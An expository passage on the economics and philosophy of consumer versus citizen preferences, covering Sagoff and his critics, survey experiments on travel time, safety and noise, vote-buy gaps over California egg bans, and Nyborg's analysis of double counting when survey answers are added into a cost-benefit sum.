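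The corrupt judge is a better example for Sagoff. Sagoff helped vote out a judge who might have saved him another fifty dollars, which was against his own interests unless keeping the judge would have cost him more than that. An economist could reply that Sagoff expected it to, because a court that does favours also lets reckless drivers off. That is possible, but Sagoff mentions no such cost.

The Colorado squawfish is an even stronger example, because free riding requires a benefit and Sagoff gets none from the fish. If protecting it costs him even one dollar in tax, the law leaves him a dollar worse off, and someone with purely selfish preferences would oppose it. Sagoff applauds the law, which can only be explained if he cares about something other than his own advantage.

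The squawfish example doesn't show that he has two orderings, however, because nothing he buys conflicts with his support for the law. Even if he had refused to give money to save the fish, one ordering could explain both choices, because people can free-ride on moral goals as well as selfish ones. Suppose that saving the fish costs $1 million, and that he thinks its survival is worth $5 of his money as a matter of principle. If he alone sends $5, the fish dies out and he loses $5. If a tax takes $5 from each of 200,000 people, the fish survives. He should therefore keep his $5 and support the tax.

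Sagoff later tried the distinction on his students, in an exercise that Keat discusses. Disney had proposed a ski resort in a fairly wild part of Sequoia National Park. Many of the students said enthusiastically that they would visit it, but nearly all of the class opposed building it. Sagoff took this as a conflict between what they wanted as individuals and what they thought the nation should do. But a student could consistently rank the untouched valley first, the resort with herself on the slopes second, and the resort with herself at home last. The question about visiting compares only the last two, so she can look forward to skiing there and still oppose the resort.

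An investigator would find two inconsistent orderings only if someone gave opposite answers when offered the same options, with the same consequences for everyone, once as a buyer and once as a voter. None of Sagoff's stories makes this comparison. The stories of the judge and the squawfish support the narrower claim that people sometimes favour a public rule for reasons other than what it will do for them, which is enough for most of his argument.

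### Arrow, Harsanyi and Sen

Economists had already found several ways to account for such reasons. In *Welfare Economic Dogmas*, a reply to Sagoff, Cookson (1996) quotes Kenneth Arrow's distinction between tastes and values. Both are rankings of social states, which are complete descriptions of how things stand for everyone. A person's tastes rank those states by his or her own direct consumption, and the person's values add "general standards of equity".

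Arrow's values therefore include self-interest. The high earner's tastes favour low taxes. If he also thinks higher taxes would be fairer, his values favour them only if fairness matters more to him than his income does. His values are what he prefers on balance, which may differ from what he thinks is right.

John Harsanyi's distinction, from a 1955 article, removes self-interest more thoroughly. A person's subjective preferences are the ones he actually has, whatever their basis, so they can include love for his family or concern for strangers. His ethical preferences are those he has when he makes himself take an impartial view. Harsanyi described this view as a choice made by someone who has an equal chance of ending up in anyone's position. If N people have well-being U₁ to U_N, the value of a social state from this viewpoint is the average,

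(U₁ + U₂ + … + U_N) / N.

Take the town whose three residents value a park at 30, 20 and 10, and suppose again that the park costs 45 and that each pays 15. They gain 15, gain 5 and lose 5. The third resident's subjective preference is against the park if she cares only about herself. But if she imagines an equal chance of being each resident, she expects

(15 + 5 − 5) / 3 = 5,

so her ethical preference is for the park, assuming that a unit of money makes the same difference to everyone's well-being. Beeson, Chilton and colleagues, in *Citizen Preferences and BCA*, build a measure of willingness to pay on this idea. In their model, people state a figure for a public project without knowing which position in society they will occupy. If the three residents cared only about themselves, each would offer 20, where before they offered 30, 20 and 10.

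Harsanyi's ethical preferences are still narrower than citizen preferences. A resident might believe that nobody should have to pay for a neighbour's recreation. She would then oppose the park even if the average gain were large, for a reason unrelated to her own position. Harsanyi could call her mistaken about ethics, but she has a view about what is right for the community.

Amartya Sen's 1977 article *Rational Fools* distinguishes sympathy from commitment. Sympathy is concern for other people that directly affects one's own welfare. Commitment is choosing an act that one expects to bring less personal welfare than another available act. A person who becomes ill at news of torture feels sympathy for the victims. A person who feels no worse but thinks torture is wrong, and gives up an evening to campaign against it, acts from commitment.

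The student who wanted the Park Service to honour the soldiers at Gettysburg fits the definition of commitment if she would pay for the restoration. Restoration does nothing for her own well-being, so if she gives $20 to the fund, then in the earlier notation

v(m − 20, 1) < v(m, 0),

and she knows it. Her payment is good evidence of a citizen preference because self-interest can't explain it. But a citizen preference doesn't require a sacrifice. A resident who thinks the bottle law is right may also gain 7 from it, and her judgment is no less sincere for that.

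### Who uses, who pays and who judges

Health economists have had to turn these distinctions into survey questions. A health service that wants to know what a treatment is worth can ask respondents to think about themselves, other people, or both. *An inquiry into the different perspectives that can be used* (Dolan, Olsen and colleagues, 2002) arranges the possibilities in a grid of six perspectives. The rows specify whom the respondent should think about, and the columns specify whether people already need the treatment or might need it later. The questions in the cells below are invented.

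| Perspective | People may need treatment later | People need treatment now |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | What would you pay now in case you fall ill? | You are ill. What would you pay to be treated? |
| Social | What is it worth to have treatment ready for others who may fall ill? | Others are ill. What is it worth to treat them? |
| Socially inclusive personal | What is it worth to have treatment ready for you and everyone else? | You and others are ill. What is it worth to treat you all? |

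Dolan and colleagues argued that the right perspective depends on the policy in question and on ethical considerations, so a survey designer can't choose one on technical grounds alone.

Tsuchiya and Watson (2017), in *Re-thinking the different perspectives that can be used when eliciting preferences*, found the grid too coarse because it defines a preference as social when other people are the patients. If a respondent says what she herself would pay to cure strangers, she is reporting what the cure is worth to her as a private person, even though she won't use it. If she estimates what the patients would pay, she is guessing their personal preferences. In either case, she hasn't said how she thinks the health service should spend its money.

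Tsuchiya and Watson ask who uses a treatment, who pays for it and who assesses its value. A preference is social in their sense only if the respondent assesses the treatment as a decision-maker would. For example, an interviewer might ask her to imagine that she is an official who decides for the whole population. Tsuchiya and Watson's revised grid combines five kinds of preference with five kinds of timing and risk, which gives 23 perspectives because two of the combinations are impossible.

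They also describe a difference between personal and social preferences about risk that has little to do with selfishness. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000 people, the expected number of illnesses is 50. Exactly 50 people might fall ill, though nobody knows who. Each person might have an independent 5 percent chance, so that about 50 fall ill. Or there might be a 5 percent chance that all 1,000 fall ill and a 95 percent chance that nobody does. Each person's risk is 5 percent in all three cases, so someone who considers only her own chance of illness should be indifferent between them.

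An official might care how illness is spread across a town, even when each person's risk is the same. She might fear the whole town falling ill at once more than a steady number of patients, or she might dislike an arrangement that guarantees that some people suffer while others escape. A respondent who shares either attitude has a preference about how harm is spread across people. Her reasons could be selfish, since nobody will be left to nurse her if the whole town is ill, but a question about her own 5 percent risk wouldn't reveal that preference.

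### Whether economists already count ethics

Some economists think the distinction between consumer and citizen preferences does not undermine their theory. In *Environmental economics not dead but thriving*, a 1993 reply to Sagoff, Kopp says economists define preferences over whole states of nature and society. He prefers coffee to tea, and he also has preferences about how he and society should behave. If "preference" covers both, an economist can put them in one ordering without treating the citizen as separate from the consumer.

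Kopp is right that one ordering can contain both, as the squawfish example shows. But he also claims that people benefit by acting on their ethical preferences. He discusses Sen's example of Richard Dudgeon, a character in a George Bernard Shaw play who is prepared to hang in another man's place and denies that he acted from love, sympathy or any interest of his own. Kopp says that Dudgeon still acted for "his own personal benefit", because he did what he preferred.

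Sagoff objects that this reasoning is circular, since it makes the claim that people benefit from their choices true by definition. Kopp would have a point about Dudgeon's welfare if letting the other man hang would have made Dudgeon miserable, but Dudgeon says otherwise, and Kopp offers no evidence against him.

Kopp also argues that ethical preferences have a price. He gives to charity because he thinks he should, but he gives less in hard times, when large gifts would leave too little for his children. This shows that he weighs one good against another, and a critic who thinks moral views never allow trade-offs should take it seriously. Yet Kopp says he also has an ethical preference for providing for his children, so he is balancing two obligations. His example doesn't show that he would change his mind about what is right in exchange for money. A person may break a promise because keeping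 it has become expensive and still think he ought to have kept it.

The broad sense of "preference" also includes many aims that few people would call ethical. *What is the general welfare* describes economic utility in a way that covers both people who may be trying to promote justice and equality and people who may want to widen inequalities or discriminate against certain groups. An analyst can't use this definition to reject any of these aims, so someone has to decide which of them should influence a public rule.

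Kopp suspects that philosophers who distrust preferences want to decide for people what is good for them. That worry applies to anyone who would replace what people say about their own lives with an expert's list of what makes a life go well. It has less force against a legislature that asks citizens what rule they favour, because the citizens are still giving their own opinions.

Cookson defends welfare economics in nearly the opposite way. He would keep moral and political values out of the calculation, because an analysis of welfare should measure welfare. He points out that "utility" used to mean a person's well-being, but economists now also use it for a mathematical function that represents the person's choices. People may base their choices on values that don't determine how well their own lives go. He thinks Sagoff refutes only dogmatic economists, who treat the calculation as a way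 of making political decisions, and not sensible ones, who treat it as information for people who must also consider other values.

If analysts followed this advice, most of Sagoff's complaint would disappear. But Cookson relies as much as Sagoff on the distinction between a person's welfare and their other values, and he admits that existing surveys can't separate the two. The survey figure for saving a wild river may combine people's pleasure in knowing it exists with their belief that nobody should dam it. Cookson would count only the pleasure, and even then altruism might lead him to count some benefits twice. He also concedes that welfare theory offers no way to compare the two kinds of value. His division of labour is sound in principle, but officials can't yet apply it with existing figures.

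### Conflicts between citizens

Keat agrees with much of Sagoff's case against pricing moral judgments but thinks Sagoff has misplaced the conflict. In Sagoff's examples, the consumer wants the car or the ski resort and the citizen wants to protect nature. Keat replies that Americans also share a belief that a good society gives everyone the chance to enjoy what markets supply, and that this is as much a view about the community as a belief in wilderness is.

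He suggests changing Sagoff's classroom exercise so that the students consider the interest of anyone who might enjoy the resort, as well as their own interest in skiing. They would then have to weigh other people's pleasure against the wilderness, and they would do so as citizens. They might still reject the resort, but approving it wouldn't be selfish.

Keat's argument corrects Sagoff's picture but leaves his distinction in place. A student's own wish to ski still differs from her opinion that people in general should have somewhere to ski. The argument rules out the assumption that citizen preferences always favour protection, and the definition of those preferences doesn't support it either. For example, a person who hates shopping may think that the town needs a shopping centre.

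Keat also concludes that citizens could debate how to make environmental decisions and choose cost-benefit analysis, thereby putting consumption ahead of nature. Sagoff could hardly object that they had failed to act as citizens. He would have to persuade them that they had chosen badly, and Keat thinks he needs standards to do that. For example, people can't settle whether a school should teach creationism just by listening politely and respecting their opponents. They also have to agree that the theory's scientific merits are relevant.

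Even citizens who agree about values have to decide how much of each thing to buy. In *Values, preferences, and the citizen-consumer distinction in cost-benefit analysis*, Orr (2007) makes this objection to critics who want surveys to record attitudes or values instead of preferences. Suppose a county has a budget of 100 and four conservation projects that cost 40 each. If a survey shows that residents strongly agree that all four are right, it doesn't help the county choose which two to fund.

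The objection works against surveys that ask only whether something is right. Citizens can also judge amounts and priorities, as legislators do when they pass a budget. An interviewer could tell residents about the 100 projects and ask which ones the county should choose. The residents would have to consider costs, but they would not have to say what any project was worth to them personally.

Orr also complains that philosophers who make the distinction give no criterion for telling values from preferences, and that they overlook people who express their values in money, as the battlefield donor does. A partial criterion is to ask what would change a person's answer. A mill worker who would stop supporting the dust limit when he retired supported it for his own sake, while one who would go on supporting it probably thinks it right. The test can't sort every answer, because people may not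 know what they would do and many will have both reasons.

### Votes that cost almost nothing

In their 1993 book *Democracy and Decision*, Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky gave a reason to doubt that votes are better evidence of citizen preferences than purchases are, even though a voter is choosing for everyone. Because one vote rarely decides an election, a voter gives up very little by voting against his own interests. He can use the vote to express an attitude, much as a fan cheers for a team without expecting to change the score.

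Voting to express disapproval can have almost no expected cost. Suppose that removing the corrupt judge would cost Sagoff another fifty dollars in tickets, and that Sagoff's vote has a 1-in-10,000 chance of deciding the election. The expected cost of voting against the judge is then half a cent, which almost any satisfaction in condemning corruption would outweigh. The vote is still evidence that Sagoff disapproved of the judge, but it doesn't show that he would have paid fifty dollars to remove him.

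The same arithmetic weakens the free-rider explanation in a large electorate. A resident who gains 7 from the bottle law has a selfish reason to support it if her vote decides the outcome. But if the chance of that is 1 in 10,000, her expected gain from voting for the law is 0.0007, which would hardly justify the trip to the polling station. Self-interest can explain which side she prefers, but it gives her almost no reason to vote.

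Munger, who accepts much of this reasoning, thinks that it reverses the usual comparison between the two roles, and that voters behave more like the caricature of the selfish consumer than real consumers do. A shopper gets the phone she chooses and suffers if it is a bad one, so she has a reason to find out about it. A voter usually gets whichever candidate other people chose, so she has little reason to study the policies and may vote for whatever makes her feel good, at other people's expense if enough voters do the same.

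Low stakes can also make a vote more honest. Someone who would keep quiet about a corrupt judge to save fifty dollars may vote against him when doing so costs half a cent, and that vote reveals a moral opinion that self-interest would otherwise hide. But low stakes also make it easier to vote out of spite or party loyalty, and they do nothing to make voters check their facts. Hypothetical surveys have the same problem, including the poll on environmental improvements regardless of cost.

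## What studies find when they measure both

Whether people want different things as consumers and as citizens is partly a factual question, which researchers can test by offering people the same good in both roles. Travel time is a convenient good to use because governments already put a price on it. The value of time is the money a traveller would give up to save a minute. Analysts usually estimate the value of time from surveys in which drivers choose between a slow, cheap route and a fast, expensive one. Time savings often make up most of the benefits in a cost-benefit analysis of a road. Mouter and Chorus (2016), in *Value of Time*, tested whether Dutch drivers would put the same price on a minute if the government were paying for the time savings.

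### Paying for a faster road

Mouter and Chorus surveyed 719 people who drove to work at least three days a week. Each read one of eight descriptions and then made 16 choices. In the plainest consumer version, respondents compared their usual route with an alternative that might be 11 minutes faster and 60 cents more expensive. In the citizen version closest to this one, the government was considering expanding a road they used, which would save them the same 11 minutes at a cost of 60 cents per trip. The money would come from taxes already collected, so total taxes would not rise, but less would be left for other government projects.

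Half the versions replaced the cost per trip with a single sum per taxpayer. To make the two comparable, Mouter and Chorus added up €1 per trip for 100,000 commuters, each making 500 trips a year for 100 years. They discounted the total and divided it among ten million taxpayers, which gave about €95 each, and rounded this to €100. The table converts the single sums back at that rate.

| Option | Source of the money | Who saves time | Value of a minute (cents per trip) |
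|---|---|---|---|
| Faster route | Own income, per trip | Respondent | 5.0 |
| Road expansion | Own income, per trip | Respondent | 3.2 |
| Road expansion | Collected taxes, per trip | Respondent | 10.3 |
| Road expansion | Collected taxes, per trip | 100,000 people, including respondent | 10.8 |
| Road expansion | Collected taxes, single sum | 100,000 people, including respondent | 11.1 |
| Road expansion | Respondent's own past taxes, single sum | 100,000 people, including respondent | 12.8 |
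| Road expansion | Collected taxes, single sum | 100,000 other people | 7.5 |
| Road expansion | Own income, single sum | 100,000 other people | 1.1 |

Drivers valued saving a minute of travel at 5.0 cents when they paid for a faster route themselves, and at 10.3 cents when taxes already collected paid for a bigger road. The difference is almost three standard errors, which would rarely arise by chance.

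An obvious explanation is that people are careless with money that has already left their pockets. Mouter and Chorus reject it because of the model they fitted to the choices. The model gives the faster option a score,

score = a × (minutes saved) − b × (cost in cents) + a random term,

and the higher the score, the more likely people are to choose that option. The value of a minute is a/b. For drivers paying for a faster route, a was 0.0850 and b was 0.0170, which gives 5.0. For drivers spending collected taxes, a was 0.165 and b was 0.0160, which gives 10.3. So b, the weight on money, hardly changed, while a, the weight on time, nearly doubled. Mouter and Chorus conclude that people are as careful with a euro of tax money as with a euro of their own, but value a minute more when it comes from government action.

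However, this comparison changes both the project, from a private route to a government one, and the source of the money, from the driver's own to taxes. The drivers who had to pay for the road expansion themselves help separate the two effects. For them, a was 0.0757 and b was 0.0236. Their version and the one with collected taxes involve the same project and differ mainly in who pays, and b is about a third lower in the tax version, a difference of 2.2 standard errors. People were therefore freer with tax money than with their own for the same project. Careless spending is probably part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, since a also more than doubled.

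The estimates of a and b also depend on how erratically people answer. More erratic answers shrink both numbers but leave a/b unchanged. If the drivers spending taxes had answered half as erratically as those choosing a route, their numbers would have to be halved for a fair comparison, to 0.0825 and 0.0080. Time would then matter about as much to them as to the drivers choosing a route, and money half as much, which fits the careless-spending explanation. Mouter and Chorus's model assumes that people answer equally erratically in every version. Answers to their follow-up questions suggest that if the groups differed, the drivers spending taxes probably answered more erratically, since they were less sure of their choices and found them harder.

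Self-interest is a bigger problem for calling the 10.3 cents a citizen preference. A commuter who uses the road, and whose taxes won't rise, has a selfish reason to want it expanded. *The valuation of environmental externalities and travel time. A citizen perspective* adopts Mouter and Chorus's definition of citizen preferences as preferences about how to allocate taxes. By that definition, a driver who chooses to spend public money on his own commute is expressing a citizen preference, even if he hasn't considered what is right for the community.

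The answers from people who would not use the road are better evidence. They valued a minute saved for 100,000 strangers at 7.5 cents when the money came from taxes already collected, about a third less than people who would benefit themselves. This is above the 5.0 cents that drivers would pay for their own time, but only by 1.6 standard errors, so the difference could easily be chance. When respondents had to pay for the strangers' minutes out of their own income, the value dropped to 1.1 cents. That drop is far too large to be chance, and it shows that people favour public spending on others that they would hardly fund on their own. Free riding could produce the same result, if people want a moral goal met but leave others to pay for it.

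### Time against safety

In *Do individuals have different preferences as consumer and citizen?*, Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee (2017) report five experiments in which respondents chose either between hypothetical routes as drivers or between routes or policy options as citizens. Respondents gave substantially more weight to safety, relative to travel time, when they chose as citizens.

This is compatible with the earlier finding that citizens value time more than consumers do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver would pay 5 cents to save a minute and 50 cents to avoid a certain accident risk. Avoiding the risk is then worth ten minutes to her. As a citizen, she would have the government spend 10 cents on the minute and €3 on the risk, so avoiding it is worth thirty minutes. Her value of time has doubled in money but fallen by two-thirds relative to safety. Time loses value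 relative to safety whenever people's value of safety rises by a larger factor than their value of time.

The example assumes that someone who knows the price of a minute and the price of a risk can work out how many minutes the risk is worth. Hess, Orr and Sheldon (2012), in *Consistency and fungibility of monetary valuations in transport*, tested this assumption on 397 people who had recently made a rail journey of about an hour to or from London. Each respondent traded time against money, safety against money, and safety against time. At a fare of £15, they valued a minute at 11.07 pence. They valued 1,000 fewer injuries a year at £3.34 when they traded safety against money, and at 42.75 minutes when they traded it against time. If £3.34 and 42.75 minutes are worth the same, a minute is worth 7.81 pence, 29 percent less than when they traded time against money directly. At 11.07 pence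 a minute, 42.75 minutes are worth £4.73, 42 percent more than respondents would pay directly for the safety gain.

These passengers valued time more highly when they traded it against money than when they traded it against safety, even though none of them had changed roles. Hess and colleagues suggest that this is because people keep separate mental accounts for different kinds of spending, but say they can't be certain. A researcher who measured drivers' value of time in money and citizens' value of time in safety would therefore find a gap even if the roles made no difference. Mouter and colleagues avoided this problem by having people trade time against safety in both roles.

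In *The consumer-citizen duality*, a 2018 follow-up, Mouter, van Cranenburgh and van Wee had respondents choose both as drivers and as citizens, then asked for their reasons. They sorted the answers into ten explanations, five of them about how people perceive risk. As drivers, respondents thought that the risk to one person was trivial, that their own risk was below average, that they could control it, and that in real life they couldn't tell a safer road from a more dangerous one. People also take fewer risks for others than for themselves, and respondents were explicitly choosing for others only when they chose as citizens.

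The other five explanations concern what the government should do. As citizens, people were more inclined to follow social norms that favour caution. They thought the government has a duty of care for the road network, while drivers are largely responsible for their own travel times. They also thought the government should build safer roads because drivers tend to pick the faster ones, and that safe roads let drivers take the fastest route without worrying about accidents.

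A driver may have the same preferences as a driver and as a citizen, but choose differently on the road because she wrongly thinks she is safer than average. She might drive more cautiously if she lost that belief. Scale can similarly make the same trade-off look different to a driver and an official. If a safer road prevents two deaths in ten million trips, each driver avoids a 1-in-5-million risk on each trip, which feels like nothing, while an official sees two people who would have died.

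The explanations about government duties come closer to citizen preferences because they are opinions about a public rule. But even these needn't conflict with what the driver wants for himself, since he may want safe roads so that he can drive fast on them.

### Noise, recreation and hedgehogs

Mouter, Ojeda Cabral and colleagues (2019), in *The value of travel time, noise pollution, recreation and biodiversity*, asked 673 Dutch adults to choose between designs for a new road near a nature area. The designs differed in travel time for 10,000 travellers a day, the number of households exposed to traffic noise, the land left for recreation, and the number of hedgehogs living in the area in 2026. Respondents didn't know whether any of these changes would affect them personally. In two of the four experiments, the government was choosing how to spend its own budget. In the other two, each household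 would pay a one-time tax of between €5 and €26, and respondents could reject the road in only one of these two.

In all four experiments, respondents most often named noise as the most important consideration and travel time as the least important. Their choices implied that sparing 300 households from the noise was worth as much as saving between 7 and 18 minutes on each of 10,000 daily trips. The official Dutch values, which come from studies of private decisions, put the equivalent saving at only about 17 seconds per trip.

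Those official values combine separate studies of noise and of time, so they have the problem that Hess and colleagues found. But the mismatches in the rail study were 29 and 42 percent. Here, respondents valued quiet, relative to time, at least 24 times as highly as the official figures imply.

The design of the questions may explain much of this gap. Travel times varied by 16 minutes across the designs, and the number of noisy households by 960. A respondent who treated those two ranges as equally important would trade one minute for 60 households. The respondents' choices implied between 17 and 43 households per minute, while the official values imply more than 1,000. Many people may have given each item roughly equal importance without working out how many people it affected. Mouter and colleagues suggest testing this by stressing to respondents that 10 to 100 times as many people save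 time as suffer noise, and they warn against relying on the exact values.

The money value of time, by contrast, was close to the official one. In one of the tax experiments, households would pay €1.25 each to save every traveller a minute, or €9.65 million across the country. That is about 17 percent more than the €8.26 million given by the official value of time. In the 2016 study, drivers' value of time doubled when they spent taxes already collected, whereas here people faced a new tax. The two studies differ in other ways, but the larger increase in the 2016 study is what one would expect if people spend money more readily once the government has it.

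Mouter and colleagues also asked respondents to explain themselves. One answered the public policy question with a consumer preference, writing, "I prefer to reduce my own travel time as much as possible." Others said that people who dislike their commute can move closer to work. A few argued that since humans want the road, humans should put up with the noise, and hedgehogs should be left alone. Separate questions about noise and hedgehogs would miss this last argument, because it depends on who gains and loses from the whole project.

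### Consumers who answer as citizens

People also do the opposite and answer questions about their own willingness to pay with opinions about what is right, as Sagoff said of contingent valuation surveys about nature. *Respondents to Contingent Valuation Surveys* (Blamey, Common and Quiggin, 1995) added evidence from a study of forest management. According to a published comment by Rolfe and Bennett, Blamey and colleagues concluded that if the answers are citizen preferences, they violate the economic assumptions behind the method, and analysts will have trouble using them in a cost-benefit analysis.

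Curtis and McConnell, in *The citizen versus consumer hypothesis*, summarise the hypothesis as the view that households have consistent preferences over private goods but not over private and public goods taken together. Someone might easily rank a new phone against a holiday but have no settled ranking of a phone against a forest. A survey couldn't then find how much that person is willing to pay for the forest, because there would be no definite amount. Evidence of ethical concern alone doesn't establish the hypothesis, since consistent preferences can include ethical aims.

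Miller, Saunders and Tait (2016), in *Consumers or citizens*, tried to control which role people took. They surveyed a sample in Canterbury, New Zealand, about managing fresh water, giving one group a consumer version of the survey and the other a citizen version. Willingness to pay did not differ detectably between the groups. But most respondents, including those who got the consumer version, said they had answered as citizens.

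The answers to that follow-up question make it more likely that the wording failed to put people into the consumer role than that people want the same thing in both roles. If so, the equal figures can't be used to compare the two. People may flatter themselves by saying they answered as citizens, but it is still risky to classify an answer by the question that prompted it. It is probably easier to keep a driver choosing a route to work in the consumer role than someone thinking about a river.

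### Banning the eggs that people buy

Researchers can avoid hypothetical answers by comparing what people buy with how they vote. In 2008, Californians voted on whether to ban small cages for egg-laying hens. The economist Jayson Lusk reports in *Why don't people vote like they shop* that 63 percent voted for the ban, although 90 to 95 percent of the eggs Californians bought at the time came from such cages. In *Why don't we vote like we shop*, he calls the result an unfunded mandate because voters made producers adopt costlier methods that shoppers had been unwilling to pay for.

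Ten years later, Californians approved Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens altogether. *Animal Welfare Ballot Initiatives and the Vote-Buy Gap* (Vukina, Oh and Moschini, 2025) reports that 61 percent voted for it, while cage-free eggs made up only 14 percent of egg purchases. The paper also describes a statewide version of Sagoff's conflict with himself over bottles. In 1976, Michigan voters approved refundable deposits on drink containers by 64 percent to 36, when returnable containers made up less than 15 percent of beer purchases and less than 25 percent of soft-drink purchases.

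These totals don't show that any individual voted one way and shopped another. Norwood (2012), in *The private provision of animal-friendly eggs and pork*, suggests that grocery shoppers may differ from voters. Many egg buyers don't vote, and a large family that buys cheap eggs counts for more in the sales figures than someone who lives alone.

Surveys can measure both preferences in the same person. In *I Will Give You My Vote but Not My Money*, Norwood, Tonsor and Lusk (2019) gave more than 3,500 people hypothetical scenarios in which they could donate their own money to a cause, support government action, or both. Most wanted a combination of public and private action. *Putting Your Money Where Your Political Mouth Is*, a summary of the study by the agricultural economics association AAEA, reports that 10 to 25 percent of Americans approve of public action for a cause but would not donate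 to it. So the conflict exists within individuals, but for a much smaller share of them than the egg figures might suggest, although donating to a cause differs from paying more for eggs.

Paul, Lusk and colleagues (2019), in *An experiment on the vote-buy gap with application to cage-free eggs*, studied the gap between how people vote and what they buy in a laboratory, using real food and money. Participants chose between snacks, some containing eggs from caged hens. According to Vukina and colleagues, the experiment gave some support to two explanations of the gap: some shoppers mistakenly believe they already buy cage-free eggs, and some people conform to what they learn others are doing. If shoppers misread the label, their purchases and votes express the same preference, and clearer labels would close part of the gap. The experiment did not support the explanations based on public goods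 or expressive voting.

Vukina and colleagues matched votes on Proposition 12, which banned the sale of eggs from caged hens, with egg purchases. They found that the gap between votes and purchases depends on how much more cage-free eggs cost and how much people's concern for hens varies. Their model explains the gap by free riding. If cage-free eggs cost $1 more a carton and 1,000 people each buy a carton of ordinary eggs, a ban would cost each person $1 but change all 1,000 cartons. A person would therefore support the ban if they would pay more than a tenth of a cent per carton to keep it from coming from caged hens. Without a ban, a person's choice changes only their own carton, so they buy cage-free eggs only if that change is worth more than $1 to them.

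Some studies find little or no gap between citizen and consumer preferences. Vukina and colleagues cite a Swedish experiment in which people's wish to avoid genetically modified food matched their willingness to ban it. A second Swedish study, on eggs from battery cages, found no significant difference between what people would pay in the market and what they would pay for regulation. In a 2020 survey on genetically modified food, most respondents made consistent voting and shopping choices, but poorer people supported regulation more than their own willingness to pay would predict. All three studies were surveys, so they avoid the mismatch between the people who shop and the people who vote, but they rely on hypothetical answers.

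Woolley (2026), in *Essays on the Economics of Animal Welfare*, estimates in dollars the gap between consumer and citizen preferences in California, using supermarket sales and precinct-level votes on Proposition 12. Purchases show what people would pay to change only their own eggs, while votes show what they would pay for everyone to change. Woolley estimates that voters valued Proposition 12's ban at about $20 per person per year, of which roughly $17 was for benefits beyond the eggs they ate themselves.

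The estimate relies on voters having considered the higher price of eggs, which a purely expressive voter wouldn't do. Woolley reports that precincts' votes varied with the local markup on cage-free eggs, so at least some voters apparently considered it. But the $17 is what remains after subtracting the private value from the total, so it mixes welfare with moral belief, as Cookson said survey figures do.

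## Whether moral judgments can be counted in a cost-benefit sum

Sagoff thought it was a category mistake to count moral judgments in a cost-benefit sum. One could give a simple reply using Woolley's figure of $17 a year for the wider benefits of the egg ban. If people will pay for what they think is right, an analyst can add those amounts to the total. Even if Sagoff was wrong, the analyst has to add the amounts without counting anything twice, and needs a reason for letting them influence a public rule.

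### Three answers of 60

The residents of the three-person town would pay 30, 20 and 10 for their own use of a park that costs 90. Suppose an interviewer asks each of them what the park would be worth to everyone in town. They know their neighbours well, so all three answer 60. An analyst who treats each answer as that resident's own willingness to pay and adds them up gets 180, twice the cost, and approves a park that is worth only 60.

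The residents have given three estimates of the same number, so the analyst should average them instead of adding them. If three surveyors each measure a field as 60 metres long, their combined estimate is 60 metres, not 180. Adding the residents' answers multiplies the park's benefit by the number of people who answer, so with enough respondents almost any project that did some good would pass.

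Nobody would make this mistake knowingly, but Nyborg (2000), in *Homo Economicus and Homo Politicus*, describes how it can happen unnoticed in an ordinary survey. Each person in her model has two orderings. One ranks outcomes by the person's own well-being and applies when he or she acts as a consumer. The other applies when the person thinks as a citizen, and it ranks outcomes by how good they are for society in that person's opinion. If u₁ to uₙ stand for how well off each of n people is, citizen j's ranking is

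W_j = V_j(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

The function V_j can differ between citizens. Harsanyi's average is one possibility, but a citizen who thinks poor people's well-being matters more will have a different function.

Nyborg (1996) had already shown, in *The Political Man and Contingent Valuation*, that a citizen's answer also depends on who she thinks will pay. The table applies Nyborg's distinctions to the park. It assumes that a unit of money makes the same difference to everyone and that citizens give everyone's well-being equal weight.

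| What residents ask themselves | Their answers | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| What would I pay for my own use? | 30, 20, 10 | 60 |
| What is the most that each of us should pay, if we all pay the same? | 20, 20, 20 | 60 |
| What should I pay, if nobody else will? | 60, 60, 60 | 180 |

Nyborg calls a person who asks the middle-row question a political man with shared responsibility, and one who asks the bottom-row question a political man with sole responsibility. Sole responsibility can produce very large figures. If each of Norway's 4.3 million inhabitants (the population when she wrote) would pay a tenth of a cent a year for some improvement, a citizen who imagines paying for it alone should be willing to give $4,300.

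An analyst can therefore add up citizens' answers in one case, when everyone assumes that everyone will pay the same. But a real survey may collect all three kinds of answer without recording which is which. Suppose that two residents report 30 and 20 for their own use, and the one who values the park at 10 thinks as a citizen with sole responsibility and reports 60. The sum is 110, and the park passes. That total is made up of

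2 × 30 + 2 × 20 + 10,

so the public-spirited resident has given her neighbours' interests double weight and her own only single weight. Nyborg derives the same result for a society of two people who both believe that everyone should count equally. The sum contradicts a moral view that everyone in the society shares.

Some survey respondents seem to think about who else will pay. Nyborg cites a 1993 study in which David Schkade and John Payne asked people what their household would pay to stop migratory waterfowl from dying in waste-oil ponds. Of the respondents, 41 percent mentioned that nobody would have to give much if everyone contributed. They offered $33 on average, against $99 for the whole sample, which implies an average of about $145 for everyone else. One respondent from a poorer group offered $1,000 a year and said it was about as much as they could afford. These answers fit the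 model, although the people who mentioned sharing the cost may have cared less about birds.

The model also provides another possible explanation for why some people refuse to name a price. When interviewers ask what compensation people would accept for losing a natural area, some demand huge sums and others won't answer. Economists have taken this as a sign that these people believe in duties to nature that money can't override. Nyborg points out that a utilitarian might also refuse. If the utilitarian considers everyone's loss but would be the only one paid, hardly any payment could make up for it. The same person might accept a modest sum if everyone received it. A refusal to name a price is therefore weak evidence that someone rejects trade-offs altogether.

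Averaging works well when people's answers differ because some of them have guessed wrongly about their neighbours, but it is harder to defend when they disagree about what is right. Suppose three residents value a project for the town at 50, 60 and 100, and the highest figure comes from a resident who gives extra weight to benefits for poor people. The average is 70 and the median is 60, so if the project costs 65, it passes when the analyst uses the average and fails when the analyst uses the median. None of the residents has made a measurement error, so the average is a compromise between moral views, and the analyst needs a reason to prefer it to the median or a majority vote.

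### Counting concern for other people

Many people who care about their neighbours would pay something to make them better off, without estimating a social total. An analyst might want to count this willingness to pay as part of what they want. Whether counting it changes the result depends on exactly what they care about.

Write gᵢ for person i's private net gain from a project, which is the benefit to that person minus what he or she pays. Suppose everyone also values each other person's net gain at a fraction a of their own. Person i then values the project at

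gᵢ + a × (the sum of everyone else's net gains).

When the analyst adds these values over n people, each person's net gain appears once in that person's own value and n − 1 times, multiplied by a, in the values of the others. The total is therefore

(1 + a(n − 1)) × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₙ).

The multiplier is positive whenever a is zero or more, so this altruism can't turn a loss into a gain or the reverse. It only makes the loss or gain larger.

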